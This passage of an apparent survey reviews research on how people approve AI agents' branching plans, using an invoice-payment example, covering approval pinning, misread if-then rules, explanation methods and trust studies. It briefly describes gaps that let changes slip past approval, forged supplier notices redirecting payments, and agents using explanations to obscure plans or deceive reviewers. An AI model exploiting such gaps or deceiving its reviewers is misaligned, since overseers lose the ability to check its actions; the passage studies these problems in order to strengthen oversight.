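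The usual remedy is to pin the approved version. The system computes a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and checks it again before the run. COBRA pins its descriptions of sites and tools this way and requires a new approval if one changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) cites a case that shows why this is necessary. After a user approved a tool's configuration in the code editor Cursor, later changes to its contents did not cause a new prompt. Cursor fixed the flaw in 2025. However, a hash of a tool's description can't detect a change in the server's behavior if the description stays the same.

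*Loop Engineering* (2026) treats an approval as a receipt that records who gave it, which action, target and version it covers, and whether the agent has already used it. Approval of one version of a plan does not carry over to the next, and permission to run something in a test environment does not cover the real one. If someone raised the invoice plan's tolerance from 5% to 10%, the agent would need a new approval.

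But this protection fails if the 5% is in a separate settings file that the receipt does not cover. In software projects, a person may approve one file that causes a computer to read many others. Hossen measured how often those other files change while the approved file stays the same. He examined 5,251 commits (recorded changes) in 20 public projects. Of these, 542 changed something that the approved run would read, and 296 of the 542 did not change the approved file. In one demonstration, he edited a separate file to reduce the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check of the approved file did not detect the edit.

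His figures also show what each kind of pinning would cost if an approval were meant to stay valid throughout that history:

| What the approval pins | New approvals needed | Relevant changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole project | 5,251 | 0 |

Pinning every file that the run reads misses no relevant changes and needs a new approval for about one commit in ten, but finding all those files is difficult. When Hossen asked two coding agents to do it, they covered the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. But for one task they chose five different sets of files in 16 runs, and in two of those runs the set included none of the 42 files that defined what would be built. The hashes were correct, so nothing in the approval record would have shown the omission. Hossen recommends treating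 the agent's list as a suggestion and checking it against a more reliable source, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads.

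## How people misread if-then rules and branching procedures

A hash can prove that a plan hasn't changed since the reviewer approved it, but not that the reviewer understood it. Much of the evidence on how well people read conditional rules comes from home automation. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") have millions of users, who write rules like "if it starts raining, close the window". Researchers call this trigger-action programming.

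These rules are far shorter than agents' plans. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023) cites a collection of 1,590 home automations, 78% of which needed only one trigger and one action. The average computer-use plan has about forty branches, so a reviewer has many more chances to make the same mistakes. Some reviewers will have more training than the people in these studies, but programmers also misread rules, and they make some mistakes that non-programmers don't.

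### Events and states

The word "if" can introduce an event, which happens at one moment ("it starts raining"), or a state, which can last for hours ("it is raining"). The difference affects how often a rule runs. In the invoice plan, "if the amount matches the purchase order, pay" could refer to the arrival of a matching invoice, which is an event, or to the fact that the invoice matches, which is a state. The invoice still matches after the payment, so software that kept checking the state would pay again and again.

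A program can also test a state just once, when it reaches that line. For the bank-details branch, the table assumes an invoice that fails both amount tests:

| Meaning of "if" | Amount matches: pay | Page shows new bank details: update and pay |
|---|---|---|
| An event | Pays once, when the invoice arrives | Acts only if the notice appears while the agent is watching |
| A state, checked continuously | Pays repeatedly | Updates and pays repeatedly while the notice is up |
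| A state, tested once per run | Pays once per run | Updates and pays once on every run while the notice is up |

The plans that Foerster and colleagues studied check each condition once, because the interpreter runs them line by line. A reviewer who is used to home automation might read "if the supplier is blocked, stop" as a rule that applies throughout the run. But the agent checks the supplier's status only when it reaches that line, so it still pays if the company blocks the supplier ten seconds later.

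Huang and Cakmak (2015) ran two user studies on these distinctions for *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*. Participants interpreted the same kinds of rule inconsistently and made errors when they tried to write rules for a given behavior.

Joining two triggers with "and" makes the problem worse. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019) repeat Huang and Cakmak's example of someone who wants an email whenever they get to work on time. A rule that sends the email if the person arrives and the clock reaches nine joins two events, so it works only if both happen at the same moment. When a rule joins two states, such as "if the door is open and the light is on", it is unclear whether the action should happen once, when both become true, or continuously while they remain true.

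An agent could easily write a rule that looks like a sensible precaution, such as "if an invoice arrives and the supplier announces new bank details, ask". But if the software treats both parts as events, the agent will almost never ask, because the two will almost never happen at the same instant.

Huang and Cakmak also distinguish instantaneous, extended and sustained actions. In the invoice plan, a payment ends immediately, but new bank details stay on file. If a forged notice gets through the bank-details branch once, the thief's account becomes "the account on file". When the next $10,000 invoice matches its purchase order, the routine branch pays the thief too, even if the forged notice is gone. A reviewer who treats the update as part of a single payment would underestimate the possible loss.

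### Choosing the words of a trigger

Andrao and colleagues examined whether better wording could prevent such confusion. They gave 11 Italian speakers without programming experience 24 everyday scenarios, half requiring an event and half a state. In one scenario, the goal was to keep water out of the house and the action was "close the window immediately". Participants completed the rule by choosing a conjunction ("as soon as", "when", "if", "while" or "as long as") and a clause ("it rains", "it is raining" or "it starts to rain"), and explained their choices aloud.

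"As soon as" clearly suggested an instant, and "while" suggested something that lasts. "If" and "when", the most common words in such rules, were ambiguous. Participants usually found a rule easier to understand when the trigger came before the action, but they sometimes preferred to put the action first because it was the main point.

In 2025, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reported that 85 non-programmers tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when" may not have helped them tell events from states any better than "if" did, so people's preferences are an unreliable guide to which wording they will understand. The study was small, and it did not measure whether people made fewer mistakes with "when" and "while".

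All the triggers in the invoice plan begin with "if". A clearer version of the bank-details line might begin "As soon as an invoice arrives, look once at the supplier's page". The reviewer could then see when the agent looks and that it won't look again. A planner could follow this style with almost no extra effort, although it wouldn't make the notice on the page genuine.

### Nine kinds of error

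Palekar and colleagues collected nine kinds of error from earlier research and examined whether eight commercial platforms prevented them. Two of the nine are the joined events and joined states described above, which software can both detect and block. The others also have counterparts in an agent's plan:

| Error | Example at home | Example with invoices | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
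| No reversal | A rule turns the lights on, but none turns them off | A forged account number stays on file | Yes |
| Conflicting rules | One rule locks the doors at night, another unlocks them when someone comes home | The amount matches and the bank details have changed | Yes |
| Chained rules | A rule sends its owner an email, which sets off a rule about new emails | A payment notice reaches the inbox where the agent looks for invoices | Yes |
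| Missing condition | The porch light goes off at 11 p.m. while its owner is still out | The bank-details branch does not check the amount | No |
| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors but not the basement | The agent does not phone the supplier | No |
| Leaked information | A rule posts private messages on Facebook | "Notify" sends bank details to a mailing list that outsiders can read | Yes |
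| Untrusted source | A stranger's Instagram photo turns on a light | The supplier's page provides the account number | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means only that software can detect the pattern. A person still has to decide whether the pattern is a mistake, because someone may want to post a photo publicly, and a company may want to take delivery dates from a supplier's page.

None of the eight platforms prevented every error in January 2019. Only two, Stringify and SmartRules, actively blocked any, and they blocked only joined events and joined states. Other platforms avoided some errors because they lacked the feature needed to make them. IFTTT, for example, did not let users join triggers. That restriction would not suit invoices, because a planner that could not join triggers could not write "if the amount matches and the supplier is not blocked, pay".

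Missing conditions seem to be common. In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, Nandi and Ernst (2016) built a tool that uses a rule's actions to determine which triggers it needs. They tested it on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, a home-automation platform, and 80% of the rules were found to have too few triggers. Palekar and colleagues describe openHAB as a system for technically skilled programmers, so skill doesn't seem to prevent these omissions. But the 80% figure depends on whether the tool correctly identifies the triggers each rule needs.

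Palekar and colleagues doubt that software can detect missing triggers from logic alone, because what is missing depends on what the user wanted. They suggest comparing a new rule with similar rules written by many other people. A company could likewise compare a new invoice plan with the plans it has already approved. If nearly all of those included a phone call before a payment to a new account, software could flag a new plan that omits the call.

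### Predicting what a faulty rule will do

A reviewer has to read someone else's rule and predict what it will do. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) tested 153 people online on a similar task. They described different ways that trigger-action rules can express time and assigned each participant to one of them. Participants then read a series of rules and predicted the results. Half the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, which involved control flow, timing or mistaken expectations about the system.

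For most of the ten classes, participants had more trouble predicting a rule's behavior correctly when the bug was present, so they were worse at reading many of the rules that most needed their attention. A company that tested its reviewers only on sound plans would probably overestimate how well they handle faulty ones.

All three sources of bugs could easily occur in an agent's plan. The overlapping triggers in the invoice plan are a control-flow problem. A price that changes between the check and the purchase is a timing problem. A reviewer who assumes the agent will recognize a duplicate invoice has a mistaken expectation.

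People can state what should or should not happen instead of predicting what rules will do. *AutoTap* (2019) describes a system that generates rules to satisfy such statements. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they wrote these statements than when they wrote the rules themselves. This supports asking the invoice reviewer "what must never happen?" before showing them the branches.

Some policies are much harder to write correctly than others. In a survey by McCall and colleagues (2023), 447 people wrote policies for smart homes, looked for undesirable patterns in rules and corrected errors. For some scenarios, over 90% wrote an appropriate policy, but for others nobody did. Participants also did not always object to patterns that security tools flag. A company should therefore test its questions on real reviewers before relying on the answers, and it should not assume that every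 warning from such a tool points to a mistake.

### Thirty people repairing faulty rules

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, observed 30 people for a total of 84 hours as they tried to repair rules in a simulated 3D house. Each person had five tasks, each starting with rules that were nearly right. In one task, a blind opened when it was dark outside. Participants went through a daily routine in the house, saw the fault, and then tried to correct the rules without breaking what already worked.

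Ten of the participants had no special tools. Five of them fully solved the easiest task, which required changing the time a light came on. Only one of the ten repaired the blind, and at most two succeeded on each of the other three tasks, so no more than 12 of the group's 50 attempts were completely correct. On three of the five tasks, most of the group's answers were completely wrong.

These people had an advantage over a plan reviewer because they knew that the rules were faulty and had seen what went wrong. But their task was harder in another way, since a reviewer can reject a plan without knowing how to repair it. In the study by Corno and colleagues, some participants made the right choice about a rule even though they misunderstood the fault. The low success rate therefore applies most directly to a reviewer who edits a plan before approving it.

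The rules had the form "IF something happens, WHILE something is true, THEN do this". A tutorial had taught everyone that IF introduces an event and WHILE a state. Even so, people in the group without tools showed confusion about the parts of a single rule in 21 of their 50 attempts, and all 21 failed. Some thought that "IF brightness goes below level 3" applied the whole time it was dark, when it applied only at the moment the brightness fell below that level.

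Others treated WHILE as a second IF. They added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting it to run at ten as well. The rule then almost never ran, because its original event rarely happened exactly at ten. One participant wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 p.m. while the gate was closed, and believed it would also close the gate. A reviewer might similarly read "pay while the supplier is approved" as an instruction to check and correct the supplier's status, although the line only assumes that some record says "approved".

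In seven attempts, people misunderstood how separate rules affected each other. Some tried to cancel a bad rule by adding another with the opposite action. For example, they kept the rule that opened the blind and added one that closed it at 10 p.m., so the blind could still open at 10:30. Adding "if the supplier is suspicious, cancel the payment" to the invoice plan could fail in the same way, because the payment may already have gone through. It is safer to add the condition to the branch that makes the payment.

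People also failed because they misunderstood the devices. In 14 attempts, they didn't know that a useful sensor existed or misunderstood what it measured, for instance by assuming that a motion detector could sense someone sitting still. Reviewers of agents' plans face a similar problem with function names. A call named "verify_supplier" might compare the account number with a trusted register, or only check that the supplier's name is spelled correctly.

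The study by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence of which mistakes people make than of how often they make them. The researchers counted a misunderstanding only when a participant revealed it, so the true numbers may be higher. They also chose the faults and the routines that exposed them, and people may behave differently in their own homes.

### Reading rules that somebody else wrote

The other 20 participants had tools that suggested repairs. Ten of them marked on a timeline when a device had acted wrongly or failed to act. A program then searched for rule changes that would have corrected enough of those cases, and showed a ranked list. For the other ten, the program inferred these moments from their behavior. For example, if a person closed a blind within a minute of its opening, the program treated the opening as a mistake.

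Both tools had participants review repairs instead of writing them, which is closer to approving an agent's plan. Participants with the tools were still often confused about the parts of a rule, but they chose a correct repair in 26 of the 43 attempts where they were confused, compared with none of 21 in the group without tools. Someone can approve the right rule without fully understanding it, as long as the program has suggested good options.

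The group that marked a timeline did significantly better than the group without tools on three of the five tasks, though they took about 11 minutes per task instead of five. The group with the automatic version did significantly better on only one task. That version worked badly when nobody noticed the fault at the time. In one task, a gate stayed open overnight, and the program never suggested a correct repair to any of the ten participants. A company that learned only from its employees' immediate corrections would have the same difficulty with a payment to a thief, which might go unnoticed for weeks.

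Reviewing also led to more misreading. Only one attempt in the group without tools showed clear signs of misreading the text, compared with 28 instances among the people who marked a timeline and 18 among those with the automatic version. Participants read "office" for "outside", "above" for "below" and "open" for "close". Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread rules they have not written themselves. The program also usually offered several repairs, so the groups with tools had more unfamiliar text to read, which may explain part of the difference.

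Either explanation is a problem for plan-level approval, because the reviewer reads a long plan that the agent wrote. A reviewer who confused "above" with "below" would read the invoice plan's 5% limit backwards. A review tool could reduce this risk by showing worked examples next to each threshold, such as "$10,300: pays and notifies; $10,700: asks".

Participants did not always choose the correct repair when a tool suggested it. For the blind that opened in the dark, both tools suggested the right repair, but only 50% to 60% of participants picked it. In ten of the 100 attempts with tools, people rejected every correct repair. One woman turned down a condition that would have kept the blind closed because she thought adding a condition would make the rule run more often. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding could delete a safeguard from a plan, thinking this made the plan safer.

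Participants could also view a timeline of what each suggested repair would have changed. The tutorial had introduced it, but they used it in only nine of the 100 attempts. Corno and colleagues' participants likewise did not open most of the simulations. When people do use such aids, the results are mixed. *Supporting end-user debugging of trigger-action rules for IoT applications* (Manca, Paternò and colleagues, 2019) reports that a tool with a simulator and conflict warnings helped users find and correct mistakes more accurately.

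In *Visual Trace Debugging of Smart Home Rules*, Shaw (2024) built a display that traces which events set off which rules, and compared a full version with one that could filter out irrelevant events. The 16 participants thought the filtered version explained causes better, but they were not significantly better at debugging with it. Performance differed significantly between types of bug, so a display that reveals an endless loop may not help much in finding a condition that can never be true.

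Participants' own ratings are not a reliable test of these tools either. On a standard usability scale, Zhang and colleagues' three groups gave average scores of 71.7, 74.9 and 72.6 out of 100, with no significant difference. The 71.7 came from the group without tools, who had failed most of their tasks. A company choosing an approval screen should therefore measure how many faulty plans its reviewers catch, rather than ask them how much they like the screen.

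### What programmers get wrong

Many people who review agents' plans will know how to program. In the house study, participants with more programming experience tended to do better, but the correlation was weak (0.275) and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also had trouble that the others didn't, because they expected features that the rules lacked.

One task involved a garage door that sometimes stayed open. Seven participants, six of whom had programming experience, gave up because they were determined to write a loop that repeatedly checked a sensor, which the system did not allow. The solution was a single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting something. Because the rule was triggered by the event that ended the state, no loop was needed to keep checking the state.

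Agents' plans often do contain loops, so that habit would cause less trouble there. Some of the other misreadings would be correct for an agent's plan. Participants who thought the house rules ran from the top of the list to the bottom were wrong, because each rule ran independently. In a plan written as a program, the order does matter, as with the invoice plan's overlapping triggers. So a reviewer who has learned to read home automations could misread an agent's plan by treating its lines as independent rules.

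People also differ on which rules they think a condition covers. Some participants believed that a WHILE condition added to one rule applied to all of them. In a nested plan, an outer condition does apply to every branch inside its block, but the reviewer has to see where the block ends. In a 200-line plan, a payment might be several screens below the condition "if the supplier is approved" and just outside its block. Repeating the important conditions beside each payment would make the plan longer, but a reviewer could judge that payment without searching for them.

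A table may also help reviewers with conditions that interact. As a list, the invoice plan has one line for the amount and another for the bank details, with no prompt to combine them. Someone who wrote it as a table of amounts against bank details, like the table of the model checker's results, would have to put "pay $40,000 to the new account" in one of the cells, or at least notice that the plan allows it.

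Such a table would be far too large for a whole plan with forty checks, but it is more practical for the few conditions that control a payment. The rest of the plan could remain a list or a program, and software could generate the table from the plan so that the two match.

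## Whether explanations help people judge plans and policies

A table of amounts against bank details would show a reviewer what the invoice plan does in each case, but not why its author chose those actions. An explanation can give the reasons, or pick out the cases that deserve attention. Researchers have tested three main methods on people, mostly with robots and video games. Applied to the invoice plan, they would work like this:

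- A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action and not that one?" If the reviewer asks why the agent updates the bank details instead of asking first, the planner writes a second plan that asks first, and compares the two.
- Model reconciliation tells the reviewer the facts that make the plan sensible. Paying 5% more than the purchase order may look careless until the reviewer learns that the contract lets the supplier add up to 5% for freight.
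- A policy summary shows a few chosen situations and what the agent does in each. For example, the agent pays a $10,000 invoice, pays a $10,300 invoice and notifies, and asks about a $9,800 invoice.

Someone who saw only those three situations would not learn that the agent can replace a supplier's bank details.

### What people ask about a plan

For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% of the questions were contrastive, although people often left the alternative unstated:

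| What people asked | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action? | 75 |
| Why this action here, and not another? | 35 |
| Why does the plan leave this action out? | 17 |
| Why does this action happen at this time? | 14 |
| Why do the actions come in this order? | 10 |
| Other | 17 |

Almost two thirds of the questions were about the choice of an action in the plan, and only a tenth were about a missing action. Reviewers who followed the same pattern would often ask about the update to the bank details but seldom about the missing phone call. The plans had no branches, so the study does not show whether people would think to question a trigger.

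To answer a question about an alternative, Krarup and colleagues' software turns the alternative into a constraint, such as "never update bank details without asking", and plans again. The user compares the two plans and can add more constraints. Users may decide that their own idea is better than the original plan. For the invoice plan they probably would, since the agent would seldom need to ask.

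When no plan can satisfy a user's request, the method in *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) names the first necessary step that the agent cannot reach. In the paper's example, a user wants one taxi for herself and three friends, and the system explains that new city rules limit a taxi to two passengers. If an invoice reviewer asked for a phone call before each payment to a new account, the explanation might be that the agent cannot make calls. The reviewer could then assign the call to an employee.

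### Facts that make a plan look sensible

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the second method with a simulated rescue robot. The robot knows where rubble has blocked the corridors of a damaged building, but its human commander has an old map, so a sensible route can look like a pointless detour. The robot explains the route by correcting the commander's map.

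If H is the person's picture of the situation and E is the set of facts that the robot adds, a complete explanation of a plan π satisfies

C(π, H + E) = min C(π′, H + E),

where C is the cost of a plan and the minimum covers every possible plan π′. In other words, once the person knows the added facts, no other plan looks cheaper.

In the main study, 27 people each saw 12 maps and judged whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when an explanation proved only that a plan would work, not that it was the best one. A majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

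The researchers had also warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not be carried out. But every plan could be carried out, so the study does not show whether explanations help people catch an invalid plan. It also did not compare people who received explanations with a similar group who did not.

The robot's facts were also true. An agent could justify the bank-details branch by telling the reviewer that the supplier's page is the official source for account numbers, and the branch would look just as sensible if this were false. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) that agents can use the same models of people's beliefs to obscure their plans or deceive. A reviewer should therefore check important facts against a source that the agent cannot edit.

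Even true facts can mislead if the explanation is too selective. In another of Chakraborti and colleagues' studies, people had to explain a route to a teammate with a faulty map. Most of them listed every difference between the maps, but those who had to be brief usually gave only the smallest set of facts that justified the route. Such an explanation can stop justifying the plan when the listener learns something else. For example, the freight clause seems to justify paying 5% extra until the reviewer discovers that this supplier bills freight separately. The researchers describe a longer type of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains later.

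The robot can also choose a plan that the commander already expects, which needs no explanation but may have a higher cost. In the study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain, compared with a cost of 16 for plans that fitted the person's map. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. People still requested an explanation for about a third of the plans that fitted their map, perhaps because finding the best route was hard or because they feared the penalty.

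### How a summary chooses its situations

A trained policy, such as a neural network that has learned to play a game, has no list of branches for anyone to read. Policy summaries therefore show the agent in action. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name. It runs the agent in simulation and gives each state s an importance score:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

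Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. The score is high when a wrong action would greatly reduce that reward. In the experiments, the program ran 50 games, kept the five highest-scoring moments and showed a short clip of each. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary to avoid filling it with nearly identical scenes.

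Suppose the invoice agent can either pay or ask, and asking costs $5 of an employee's time. For a routine invoice, the importance is $5, the difference between the two actions. For a $40,000 invoice with a forged notice of new bank details, paying loses $40,000 and asking still costs $5, so the importance is $39,995. HIGHLIGHTS would rank this case far above the routine one, as a reviewer would want.

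But that ranking requires the agent to account for the chance that the notice is forged. If it treats every notice as genuine, it estimates that paying is harmless and asking wastes $5. The importance then falls to $5, and the summary may omit the case because of the same mistake that makes the agent dangerous. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may not recognize the states that people would consider important. They suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

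The case may also never occur in the simulations. If 0.1% of runs reach the bank-details branch, the chance that at least one of 50 runs reaches it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The company would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Other methods deliberately show typical behavior. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) summarizes the behavior of a team of robots by finding the most probable path through its policy. For the invoice plan, this path would be the routine payment. If a plan has forty independent checks that each come out the usual way 99% of the time, the most probable path describes only 67% of runs.

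### Picking the better agent and noticing a fault

Amir and Amir asked 40 people to choose which of two Ms. Pac-Man players would play for them, with a bonus for picking the stronger one. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best player, because it took early risks that made it look reckless. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further when the two players were hardest to tell apart.

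Noticing a fault is closer to a reviewer's job. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, built a driving agent that drove well in three lanes of a highway but only accelerated or braked in the fourth. They scored each five-clip summary of the agent's driving by training a program to imitate the agent from those clips, then measuring how well the program predicted the agent's actions elsewhere. Among 160 people, those who saw a high-scoring summary were better at choosing when to take over than those who saw a low-scoring one.

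This fault affected a whole lane, so it was much easier to show in five clips than a branch that runs once in a thousand invoices. The study also compared a good summary with a poor one and had no group that saw no summary. In an earlier pilot, people fixated on collisions and paid too little attention to the agent's speed and lane changes. A dramatic clip of a thief receiving $40,000 could similarly distract a reviewer from frequent duplicate payments.

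Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, selected "critical states", where the best action was much better than the average action. They trained two driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations, and asked 60 people when they would take control. People who had seen ten critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy, while people who had watched a minute of driving or seen random states did not. This is some of the best evidence that a summary can produce calibrated trust, meaning that people trust the agent when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

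Seeing the critical states helped people distinguish the policies, but it also made them less likely than people in the other groups to take control from either policy, including the worse one.

Missing information was harder to notice than a wrong action. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged policies for the table-tennis game Pong. Some saw a summary in which the policy made a wrong move in a critical state, and their trust fell sharply. Others saw a summary that lacked one of the critical states, which suggested the policy did not recognize it. This second group's trust did not fall significantly, though the group showed a weak tendency to take control more often. This is worrying for the invoice plan because a reviewer who sees a sensible summary without the bank-details case may assume the agent handles that case sensibly too.

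*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people used different methods in different contexts to infer a policy from examples, and that summaries could work better when they matched the reader's method. So a summary that works well for game players may work poorly for accountants.

### When an explanation feels helpful

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people understood an agent as well as they thought they did. They trained Ms. Pac-Man players with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Guessing would give 25% correct answers:

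| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

For each method, participants' ratings of how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the one-sentence descriptions, more confident answers were less likely to be right. Participants given these descriptions also chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is acting sensibly. A reviewer with the same tendency might assume that a harmful branch has an innocent purpose.

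Amir and Amir similarly found that, in one comparison, people chose the better player significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The researchers suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

These explanations were videos, images and brief descriptions, so they are weak evidence about the effect of fluent conversation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, a March 2026 study by Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, comes closer to testing that. The researchers asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon from 19 activities that could not all fit. Each activity was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the combination with the highest total.

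One group selected questions from a menu and received answers from simple templates. The other could type questions freely or pick from suggestions, and a language model turned the planning software's answers into natural prose. For example, if someone asked how to find time to cook dinner, the answer might be that they would need to cancel a sports match. The same software worked out which activities conflicted for both groups.

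The language-model group averaged 20.8 points out of 27, and the template group averaged 20.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but participants rated the language model significantly more helpful. Given the spread of the scores, the true difference could plausibly range from roughly 1.2 points in favor of the templates to 1.8 in favor of the language model, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit.

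The study by Fouilhé and colleagues is only indirect evidence about plan approval. It used a single task and participants without planning expertise, and it measured the value of the chosen activities rather than whether anyone caught a bad plan. Participants never saw the plans themselves, only which activities fitted together. Every group received explanations, because an earlier study had found this type of explanation more useful than none. The questionnaire measured helpfulness, so the results also don't show whether fluent answers increased trust in a plan.

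The researchers offer some evidence in favor of conversation. People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, and the template group showed no such relationship. But more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder on the task. The suggested questions, which the researchers added after people in a pilot study struggled to think of any, made up 62% of those that the language-model group asked. An approval screen could likewise suggest "What happens if the bank details change?" to a reviewer who would not have thought of it.

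Fluent text can sometimes inform people as well as please them. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write summaries from descriptions of 50 runs of an agent. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos and were at least as good at identifying agents with them. However, the model wrote ten summaries for each agent, and the researchers chose one of middling similarity to the average to balance general statements with specific details. This selection could easily discard a rare branch that appeared in only one of the ten summaries, even if it had occurred in the 50 runs.

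### Explaining explicit branches

The studies of contrastive explanation and model reconciliation used fixed plans, while the summaries described trained policies. None of these studies asked people to approve an explicit conditional plan. Another part of Boggess and colleagues' study came closest, when 116 people used written conditions to predict what a team of robots would do.

Their program answers questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" It collects the states in which the drone rescues the victim and reduces them to a short logical condition. A typical answer is that one robot rescues a victim when it and either of two other robots detect the victim. Participants then looked at a map and predicted whether the rescue would happen.

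People got an average of 2.3 out of 6 questions right with a basic version of these answers, and 5.2 with a version that removed irrelevant facts and included the need for cooperation. They also rated the improved version higher on every measure, including trust, so in this case their ratings matched their performance.

This suggests that well-chosen conditions can make a branching policy much easier to predict. But the program relied on the researchers' knowledge of which facts were relevant. A similar filter for invoices that treated only the amount as relevant to payments would remove the condition about new bank details. Also, participants only had to apply the conditions, while an invoice reviewer has to decide whether they are wise.

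The great advantage of an explicit plan over a trained policy is that software can read its branches directly. It can construct an example for every branch instead of waiting for a rare case to occur in simulation. The average computer-use plan has about 40 branches, so showing both outcomes of each would take up to 80 examples. That is too many for most reviewers, but software could show those with the largest possible losses first and state how many it left out. It could also add any counterexamples from a model checker, which are useful even when the agent considers them unimportant.

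Examples of single branches would still miss harm that arises from a combination of branches. Similarly, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each agent's most likely sequence separately can mislead people about what a team will do together. An invoice summary should therefore include some complete paths.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that researchers should judge explanations by measuring what people do. A company could follow this advice by giving its reviewers some sound plans and some with planted faults, and showing explanations to only half of the reviewers. If the reviewers who saw explanations approved more of both the sound and the faulty plans, the explanations would have made them more trusting without improving their judgment.

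## How people approve agents' plans, in experiments and in daily use

Mixing sound plans with faulty ones also shows how well people judge plans without a special explanation. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) mixed the two in a study of 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight.

### Trusting sound and flawed plans alike

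The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan for each of six tasks, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Three of the plans had faults. For example, the plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, so the agent would carry out only one of them. A tutorial had told all participants that each step allowed only one action.

He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plans, another could check and correct each action during execution, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 out of 5 for quality or distrusted one rated lower.

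| Task | Plan at the start | Calibrated trust, lowest and highest group | Plan quality, no editing | Plan quality, editing allowed | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.11 to 0.27 | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 0.11 to 0.21 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 0.03 to 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% |
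| Set alarms | Sound | 0.80 to 0.97 | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 0.82 to 0.90 | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 0.75 to 0.85 | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% |

In the two groups that could not edit, people trusted about 87% of the sound plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. Calibrated trust averaged 0.50 across all groups, the same score someone would get by trusting every plan without reading it.

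The last column of the table suggests this measure is somewhat harsh. The credit card plan had a fault, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time, so people who trusted it to do so were usually right. The currency plan is a clearer failure because it never worked without editing, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

Editing did not solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made all three sound plans worse. When nobody checked the agent's actions during execution, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time in the group that could edit it. People given an editing screen may feel they ought to change something.

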